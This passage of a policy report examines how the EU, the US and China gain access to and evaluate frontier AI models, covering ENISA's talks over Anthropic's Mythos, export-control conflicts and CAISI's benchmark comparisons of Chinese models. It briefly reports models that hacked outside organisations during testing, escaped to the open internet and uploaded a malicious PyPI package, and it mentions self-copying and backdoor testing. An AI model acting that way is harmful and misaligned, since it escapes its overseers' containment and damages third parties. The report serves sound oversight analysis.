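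The Act's preamble also words the exclusion for unreleased models differently from the definition. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A company whose employees rely on an unreleased model for everyday work might not meet that condition. But recitals only help courts interpret a law, and the Act's scope still depends on placing a model on the EU market. The Commission can't widen that scope through an implementing regulation.

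In summer 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations during testing, which prompted a dispute over whether the Act covers testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

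The official's view makes practical sense, since a hospital suffers the same harm whether or not the model that attacked its computers was on sale. It fits the legal text less well, because people don't normally describe a model's escape from a laboratory as putting a product on the market. Even if a court accepted the view, the Commission would gain access only after something had gone wrong, and would still have no general right to test a new model before launch.

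### Conflict with American export controls

A developer might also face contradictory orders. The Commission would have counted as a foreign person under the US letter of June 2026. If the US government imposed similar controls again, a developer could commit a crime in the United States by obeying an access decision, or could face a fine in Europe for disobeying it.

Articles 92 and 101 contain no exception for this situation. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine, and would probably be lenient with a company that had applied for a licence and failed to get one. The Commission could also send American experts to work on the developer's premises, but the findings they gave it could not include any controlled technology. The conflict would be worst over model weights, where the American case for export controls is strongest.

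### Whether the Commission has used the power

There is no public evidence that the Commission has adopted an access decision. In early December 2026, a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This is good evidence about those two companies, but it doesn't cover other providers, and the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce its access decisions.

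The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

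In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

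These questions may be leading towards an evaluation, since the Commission can test a model to check compliance only after written information has proved insufficient. Three European policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter to EU leaders calling for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. This reliance on self-declaration is the best reason to use Article 92 soon, because a company's written answers cannot show whether its own tests missed something.

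The Commission has reasons to wait. It has few specialists, its legal position on the summer's incidents could be challenged, and a member of the European Parliament warned in August that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. If the Commission lost its first case in court, later access decisions would be harder to enforce. It could reduce the risk of losing by starting with a model that is clearly on the European market and asking for a limited form of access.

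Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Even after opening them, the Commission would need a separate decision to get access to a model, and it can adopt that decision without waiting for formal proceedings.

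## How the European Union sought access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but no EU institution was among them. The Commission could not demand access until August, so it negotiated for it. On 10 September it confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, a later model in the same family. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

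### The first meetings

Most of the early partners were American companies, including banks such as JPMorgan. According to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States known to have the model. European officials worried about flaws Mythos had found in software their banks used. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the European Central Bank called euro-area banks together to discuss the risk and that finance ministers demanded access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to get the model for ENISA.

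By 11 May Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times without granting it access to Mythos. It had also declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the hearing that "our analysis of the model" had shown significant capabilities. Her staff had no access to Mythos, so their analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic and others had published.

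It is unclear how firmly the Commission had asked for access by then. When a journalist asked whether it had requested access at all, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### OpenAI's offer

In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads the company's work with governments, made the offer in writing. Osborne said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. The offer also made OpenAI look more cooperative than its main rival, with no obvious downside for the company.

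The Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer before deciding who would use the model. On 11 May Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients. A day later, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments. When Politico asked how the EU would keep such a tool secure, Regnier promised only that the Commission would take precautions where necessary, a weaker assurance than a company would have wanted before sharing a more dangerous model.

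### The invitation to ENISA

On 28 May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access in person. *Anthropic to give EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos* (Volpicelli, 2026) reports that the company told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. On 1 June, an ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer but said "the conditions are still being agreed".

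One condition of access was that the EU first set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández that the priority was now to agree a framework for secure access (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

Neither side published a list of the safeguards, but Glasswing partners' access arrangements suggest what the safeguards would need to cover. Partners use the model through Anthropic's own interface or a cloud provider, so ENISA wouldn't have to guard the weights. It would have to protect its accounts, because anyone who stole one could use the model to attack others, and its results, because criminals could exploit a list of unrepaired flaws in European hospitals or power stations.

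The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Dubois and Murgia. If ENISA uses Mythos to check a program, the program's code goes to computers outside ENISA's control, where the model also produces its report on the program's weaknesses. An agent working inside a live network might also come across passwords or personal data. ENISA would therefore want Anthropic to keep as few records as possible, while Anthropic would want enough to notice misuse of the model. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* also reported that the question of Anthropic's access was open in early June, and neither side has explained how they resolved it.

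Money was less of an obstacle. Glasswing participants paid $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. At those prices, checking a program of 10 million tokens and generating a million tokens of output would cost $375. A thousand such checks would cost $375,000, a noticeable expense but one a public agency could probably afford. The Next Web reported that it was still undecided whether ENISA would pay commercial rates.

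The same article suggests the sides were probably also arguing about where data would be stored, which systems ENISA could test and whether it could share findings with member states. This is a sensible guess. If ENISA found a flaw in software that runs the Spanish electricity grid, it could do little good without telling Spain.

### From the export order to September

The US export order of 12 June interrupted the talks. Under the order, ENISA would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5 because it is a foreign public body. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as confirming a fear Europeans had already been discussing, that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American AI.

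On 1 July, a day after the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would "intensify" discussions (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). Six days later, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that ENISA had gained restricted access. Bertuzzi probably treated the invitation as access, since the Commission didn't confirm any testing until September.

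The export order explains only part of the delay. About 101 days passed between the public news of the offer and the confirmation that ENISA was testing the model. The controls were in force for 18 of those days, and 72 came after they were withdrawn. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over foreign Glasswing members during the summer. The nature and scope of ENISA's access were also in dispute for months, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Nobody involved has said which of these caused most of the delay.

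Regnier announced on 10 September that ENISA had been given access to Mythos, crediting "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release by OpenAI on 3 September. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because the company had been dealing with the EU over cyber models since May. Early access to Astra is also much more useful if ENISA got a version with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did. Neither case shows that ENISA could test a model before its first release.

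The Commission's new legal powers may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. In May, Regnier said that once the powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. ENISA got access within six weeks of that date. But ENISA could also have got access then because Anthropic had finished clearing its foreign partners with Washington, and the Commission hasn't said whether pressure made a difference.

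### What is known about the terms

Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and has no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment on the arrangement. When the Commission announced the testing, neither it nor Anthropic said which configuration ENISA had. The configuration matters because a version that refuses to write attack code might still be useful for finding flaws, but ENISA couldn't use it to measure what a skilled attacker could do.

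The public also doesn't know how long the access lasts, whether Anthropic can end it at will, what records the company keeps, whether ENISA may publish what it finds, or where the tests take place. The Commission has promised a secure testing platform, run by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, by the end of 2026. ENISA started on Mythos 5 months before that deadline, so it may have had to use another environment.

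That environment needs to be secure. On 9 September, the day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. ENISA would face the same risk AISI faced in July if it let an agent search for vulnerabilities without proper containment.

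### ENISA's work and the AI Office's

ENISA helps Europeans find and repair weaknesses in their computer systems, while the AI Office checks whether developers comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between testing for these two purposes and notes that each needs different skills and resources.

If a model might be used to protect a hospital's network, ENISA would want to know how many real flaws it finds, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it can suggest a repair that doesn't break the appointment system. The AI Office would want to know whether a criminal could get around the model's safeguards and use it to attack the hospital, and whether the developer had checked for that problem. A model could do very well in ENISA's tests and badly in the AI Office's, and its safeguards matter more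 the better it is at finding flaws.

ENISA was the EU body known to have hands-on access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has tested any version of Mythos. It may have used GPT-5.5 Cyber, if Schaefer's account of OpenAI's offer is right.

Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement, for a purpose other than checking compliance with the AI Act, which ENISA doesn't enforce. The Next Web therefore overstates the case when it describes ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system that the Act was designed to create.

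Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured evaluations by AISI because it has no regulatory power. Developers would have the same reason to prefer ENISA to the AI Office. If ENISA's staff find that the safeguards on Mythos 5 are weak, they can't order Anthropic to fix them. Whether they may even tell the AI Office depends on the unpublished terms, and "defensive use" could be read as allowing or forbidding it.

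The Commission plans to start supporting a separate European capacity for evaluating models in 2027, because most leading external evaluators are based outside Europe. It would assess systemic risks and how well developers reduce them, which is much closer to the AI Office's work. It would also help developers follow the Code of Practice, and the AI Office could use it as a source of external evaluations.

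### The arguments for caution and for access

Anthropic said little in public during the talks. According to heise online, it had earlier said it was limiting access because the model was skilled at finding vulnerabilities and could be misused. Each additional organisation with access adds accounts that someone could steal and people who could leak results. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best external testers, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while AISI had a proven record.

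That was a fair reason to go to AISI first, but it became less convincing in June, when Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. A specialised cybersecurity agency is hardly riskier than a typical company in that group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the *Financial Times* in April that the company was keen to share Mythos with governments allied to the United States.

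The US government seems to have been the larger obstacle. Citing national security, it had blocked at least some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to widen the programme, and Anthropic required US clearance before giving foreign governments access, according to Quartz (2026). Officials were concerned about foreign governments in general rather than the EU in particular, according to a CNBC report summarised by MEXC. The Commerce Department had not yet placed any known export control on an AI model, so Anthropic was apparently deferring to the government's wishes rather than following a licensing rule.

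The security concern was real. American agencies said in June that Mythos had found exploitable vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within a few hours. A foreign agency with access to the model could find the same vulnerabilities, as could anyone who stole its account. That risk is a good reason to repair American systems first and set strict conditions on foreign users, but a poor reason for an open-ended delay, because other developers were building models with similar skills and OpenAI was already offering one to the EU.

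The European case for access starts from the risk that a bank in Frankfurt can be attacked with Mythos, or a model like it, even if no one in Germany has been allowed to examine it. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, warned that European banks were especially vulnerable because they depend on ageing software and a failure at one could spread to others. Leading American banks already had the model. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU must have access "on equal terms".

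Europeans got some protection even without access to Mythos. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw it found with Mythos, customers in Europe receive the same update. The argument for European access is much stronger for systems that no Glasswing partner is likely to check, such as a national tax system or a bank's own payment software, because someone in Europe has to test them.

Some experts thought the danger of waiting was exaggerated. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to repair their own flaws. *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (Foo, 2026) said on 1 June that fears of Mythos enabling attacks "now seem overstated". But a government can't easily judge whether fears are overstated when it has to rely on the developer or on another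 country's institute. By June the European argument for access was the stronger one, at least for ENISA, provided the agency could offer a secure place to work.

### If the Commission orders access and Washington requires a licence

The EU now has a legal power it lacked in April to order a developer to give it access to a model, but a US licence requirement could still block that access. Suppose an American developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and earns €2 billion a year from one model in the EU. The public version has strong safeguards, and the US Commerce Department tells the developer that it needs a licence to let any foreign government use the version without them. A month later the European Commission, worried about cyberattacks, orders the developer to give the Commission's evaluators the version without safeguards within 30 days.

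(An order as broad as the one of June 2026 would create a slightly different problem. The developer would probably have to cut off its European customers as well, so it would lose its European income before the Commission asked for anything.)

The developer's easiest first step is to apply for the licence and ask the Commission for more time. This requires only modest legal fees and some delay, and it gives the developer evidence that it tried to comply. But the Commission doesn't have to extend its deadline, and if the Commerce Department relied on the same military intelligence rule as in June, it would refuse the licence by default.

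In the meantime, the developer could offer anything that doesn't need a licence, such as the public version, written answers and summaries of its own tests. Evaluators could use these to check the model's safeguards, but they would learn much less about what the model can do without its safeguards. The developer might also suggest that the Commission appoint American experts to test the model in the United States. US citizens don't count as foreign persons under the deemed export rule, but these experts would be working for a foreign public body, so a careful developer would want the Commerce Department's written agreement first.

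If the licence is refused, the developer could obey the Commission anyway, but it would risk criminal and civil penalties at home and might provoke wider controls on its products. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that such controls could come quickly. A company whose staff, computers and largest customers are in the United States would almost certainly not take these risks.

The developer could instead obey the US government and accept a European fine of up to €600 million. A court might well reduce the fine, because complying with the EU would have meant breaking American law. But the Commission can also move to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

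If the developer left the EU voluntarily, it would lose about €167 million of revenue a month, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine in under four months. Leaving might not cancel a fine for the earlier refusal either. European businesses would lose a useful product, while criminals elsewhere could still try to use the model against them.

A rational developer would therefore apply for a licence, offer the Commission a limited test and, if the US government still refused the licence, contest the fine. The American restriction would probably prevail over the European order. The Commission could then ask for a less sensitive form of access, but this would let the US government decide how thoroughly the Commission can inspect a model sold to Europeans.

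The two governments could avoid most of this by dealing with each other directly. In June the Commerce Department exempted named organisations from its controls on Mythos 5, and it could do the same for the AI Office or ENISA. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they escalate. The group would be more useful if it agreed in advance which European evaluators could receive restricted models and under what security conditions, because one that first met after a shutdown would be too slow.

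The Commission promised to publish a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber skills. It will also cover what the EU should do if a company or foreign government cuts off that access. The Blueprint will impose no new obligations on developers, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the wider action plan has no legal force either. The Blueprint could help the next European agency explain to a developer how it will keep a model secure, but it can't provide the American licence.

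## China: state testing before release, and foreign testing of open-weight models

A Chinese company must satisfy a regulator about a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. No American federal law or British law requires this. But the Chinese assessment is mostly about what a chatbot may say, much less about whether someone could use it to attack a computer network or make a weapon. Foreign governments test Chinese models for those dangers themselves, which they can do because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

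### How a model reaches the Chinese public

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or help to mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing, so the process works much like licensing.

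The measures exclude research and development, as well as business uses that don't serve the public directly. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months without an assessment. The measures also don't seem to cover a developer that only posts its weights on a foreign website, because that isn't a service to the public in China.

Assessors work from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main tests work as follows:

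1. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and updates them at least once a month.
2. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and have people judge the answers. They also run a check of the same size with software. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable on each check. The standard applies this to the model's raw output, before any filter has changed it.
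3. Assessors then try at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.
4. They also inspect the training data. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. Software checks a tenth of all the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

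Some of the questions that a model should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass the test by training its chatbot to avoid every sensitive subject.

Providers can run these tests themselves, and they must repeat their own assessment after an important update to a model. The standard also serves as a reference for regulators and outside testing institutions. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

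### Content and dangerous capabilities

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

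This emphasis fits the history of Chinese AI rules. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of China's early regulations on algorithms and AI. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, concludes that the standards reflect leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also doubts that companies will follow the standards closely while rushing to release new models.

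The 31 risks don't include a model's ability to break into computers or help with a pathogen. A chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions could still fail, because the list includes promoting terrorism and any other illegal content. But assessors following the standard judge answers to single questions. They don't give the model software tools and several hours to attack a practice network, so a very capable hacking agent could pass if it refused the obvious requests. The 90% pass mark is much too low for the worst dangers, because a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass.

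The Chinese assessment goes deeper than most Western testing in one way, because assessors examine the training data itself, records of its sources and the contracts under which the company bought it. Charnock and colleagues reserve even information about the make-up of datasets for their highest level of access. The standard also requires providers to check regularly for backdoors, which are easier to look for when the training records are available.

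Chinese researchers test for dangerous capabilities outside the filing system. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also tested models for hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, manipulation and the ability to copy themselves. Researchers at Fudan University, which helped to draft the national standard, had already run self-copying experiments in 2024. This work resembles some of AISI's, but the standard doesn't require models to pass such tests before release.

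Chinese courts may give developers another reason to test. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that had never tested an agent for dangerous behaviour would probably find it harder to show that it had taken enough care.

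### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The first covered DeepSeek's models, which lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation also covered censorship. CAISI later judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

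CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is an example of how it tests open-weight models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. They never used Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not see the questions.

Staff chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to offer the same one to its customers. They used the settings that Z.ai recommends, then repeated two of the company's own published tests to check that they had set the model up properly, since a badly installed model would look weaker than it is. On the mathematics tests, scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

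For the comparison, CAISI tested American models with their outer filters switched off. Its agreements with the developers help make this possible. CAISI left each model's trained refusals in place, including GLM-5.2's. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
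| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private test) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models came close to the American ones on science questions but fell well behind on hacking and the private programming test. Developers may have trained their models on public test questions, which would raise the scores. The science test is also nearly too easy for all five models, so their scores could be close even if their abilities differ.

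GLM-5.2's safeguards performed unevenly in testing. It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused to develop an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 public techniques for hijacking an agent worked on it.

### Measuring the gap in months

CAISI combines each model's results on the separate tests into one number using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

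CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the model at 800 points, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI estimates the gap in months by finding an older American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking, so its lag was about six months overall and about four in hacking.

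AISI joined CAISI in testing the next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. One was ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That success probably matters more to defenders than the average, because an attacker can try many times. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it.

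### Disagreement over the results

DeepSeek's own figures suggest a smaller gap than eight months. They put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI says this is because V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including private ones that no developer could have trained on. CAISI also says that it committed to its set of tests in advance rather than picking them according to the results.

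That answers the charge that CAISI chose tests because V4 did badly on them, but it doesn't show that the original set was fair, and outsiders can't check the scores on a private test. CAISI also sets the same text limit for every model on its agent tasks. This keeps the comparison simple, but it may understate what a cheap model can do for an attacker, who could spend the money saved on more attempts.

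The Kimi K3 figures need more caution. The two institutes estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which they said made the estimate less certain. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the institutes compared its 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for unnamed top American models. The same assessment gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 24%, up from 21.4% two weeks earlier, without explaining the change. The difference is too small to affect the ranking but larger than the margin of error CAISI gave for the first score.

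CAISI also has an institutional interest in the results, since its mandate includes defending American AI companies against foreign regulation, but the results don't look like simple propaganda. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models behind on cost, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. A more serious problem is that CAISI publishes too little about American models for readers to tell whether it treats them as severely. Its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 also have no section on censorship, which supports Khanna's complaint that it had stopped publishing on that subject.

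The gap may also have narrowed since the summer. In October the Korean newspaper ETNews reported new results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). In its results, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth overall, three points behind the best American model, and a DeepSeek model came second in a cybersecurity test. These results come from newer models and different tests, so they don't contradict CAISI's. But an official figure for the gap can be out of date within a few months.

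The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised a different criticism in a November report on Chinese models, warning that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This worry is fair, since a test of hacking skill is unlikely to reveal hidden behaviour such as a backdoor.

### What open weights allow

Testers with the weights are well placed to look for hidden behaviour because they have white-box access without needing anyone's permission. The developer can't switch versions of the model during testing, read the testers' logs or end their access. Other researchers can download the same file and repeat the work.

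CAISI hasn't used all of this freedom in its published work. It left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as CAISI's safeguard results suggest.

Testers need a lot of computing power. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes Kimi K3 as so large that demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling it. A small institute might have legal access to such a model but be unable to run it.

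Timing is the larger limitation. Kimi K3 went on sale on 16 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, but they could run only a small set of tests because of how the model was hosted. They warned the public before the weights were due out, which is unusually early for a Chinese model. Moonshot had no duty to wait for them or to change anything. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, more than three weeks after anyone could download the model.

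Testers also cannot learn directly about models that a company keeps to itself by studying its open weights. The weights do not come with the developer's records, some of which Chinese assessors can request under the national standard.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

Foreign testing depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their weights, and the Chinese government is taking more control over these releases. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November.

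The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, so exporters would need a licence for those. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned items include core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities.

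Officials presented the draft as a way to protect national security and core technologies while keeping China open to trade, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, similarly said in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that a control is not a ban in most cases.

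A registration requirement began immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, even if the export is already under way. The requirement covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. The company must name the recipient, the country and the intended use.

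The draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Foreign evaluators can therefore keep testing GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and any other model whose weights are already public. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a new model, which isn't public until someone releases it. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). That suggests officials expect to be told about an open release beforehand. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so the government doesn't seem to want to stop them.

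### Handing a restricted model to a foreign evaluator

If the developer agreed, AISI could probably use an online interface to test an unreleased Chinese model that contained restricted technology. The draft's controls exclude access through interfaces, websites and apps, even when the underlying model uses controlled technology. This is less restrictive than the American order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which treated remote use by foreigners as an export.

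Getting the weights would be much harder. Sending them to London would probably count as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, so the developer would have to register now and obtain a licence once the new catalogue applies. The ministry would learn from the form that the recipient was a foreign government body. If the model contained prohibited technology, the developer couldn't send the weights.

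AISI might offer to send staff to work on the developer's computers in China. The notice doesn't list this as an export that needs registration, but it lets the ministry add other cases, so a cautious company would ask the ministry first. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns foreign companies that the proposals could affect their access to key technologies, and a foreign government asking about a model's hacking skills is unlikely to be treated more leniently.

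The cyber items would affect evaluators most. Foreign testers most need to see a model before release if it is very good at finding vulnerabilities, but officials may be least willing to allow the release of such a model. Blocking its open release would make it harder for attackers abroad to get, which is a real benefit. But foreign institutes would lose their only reliable way of examining it in depth, while people in China could still use it.

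### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China have no published agreement that lets either government test the other country's models. The two countries agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the American side had also announced a channel for AI incidents.

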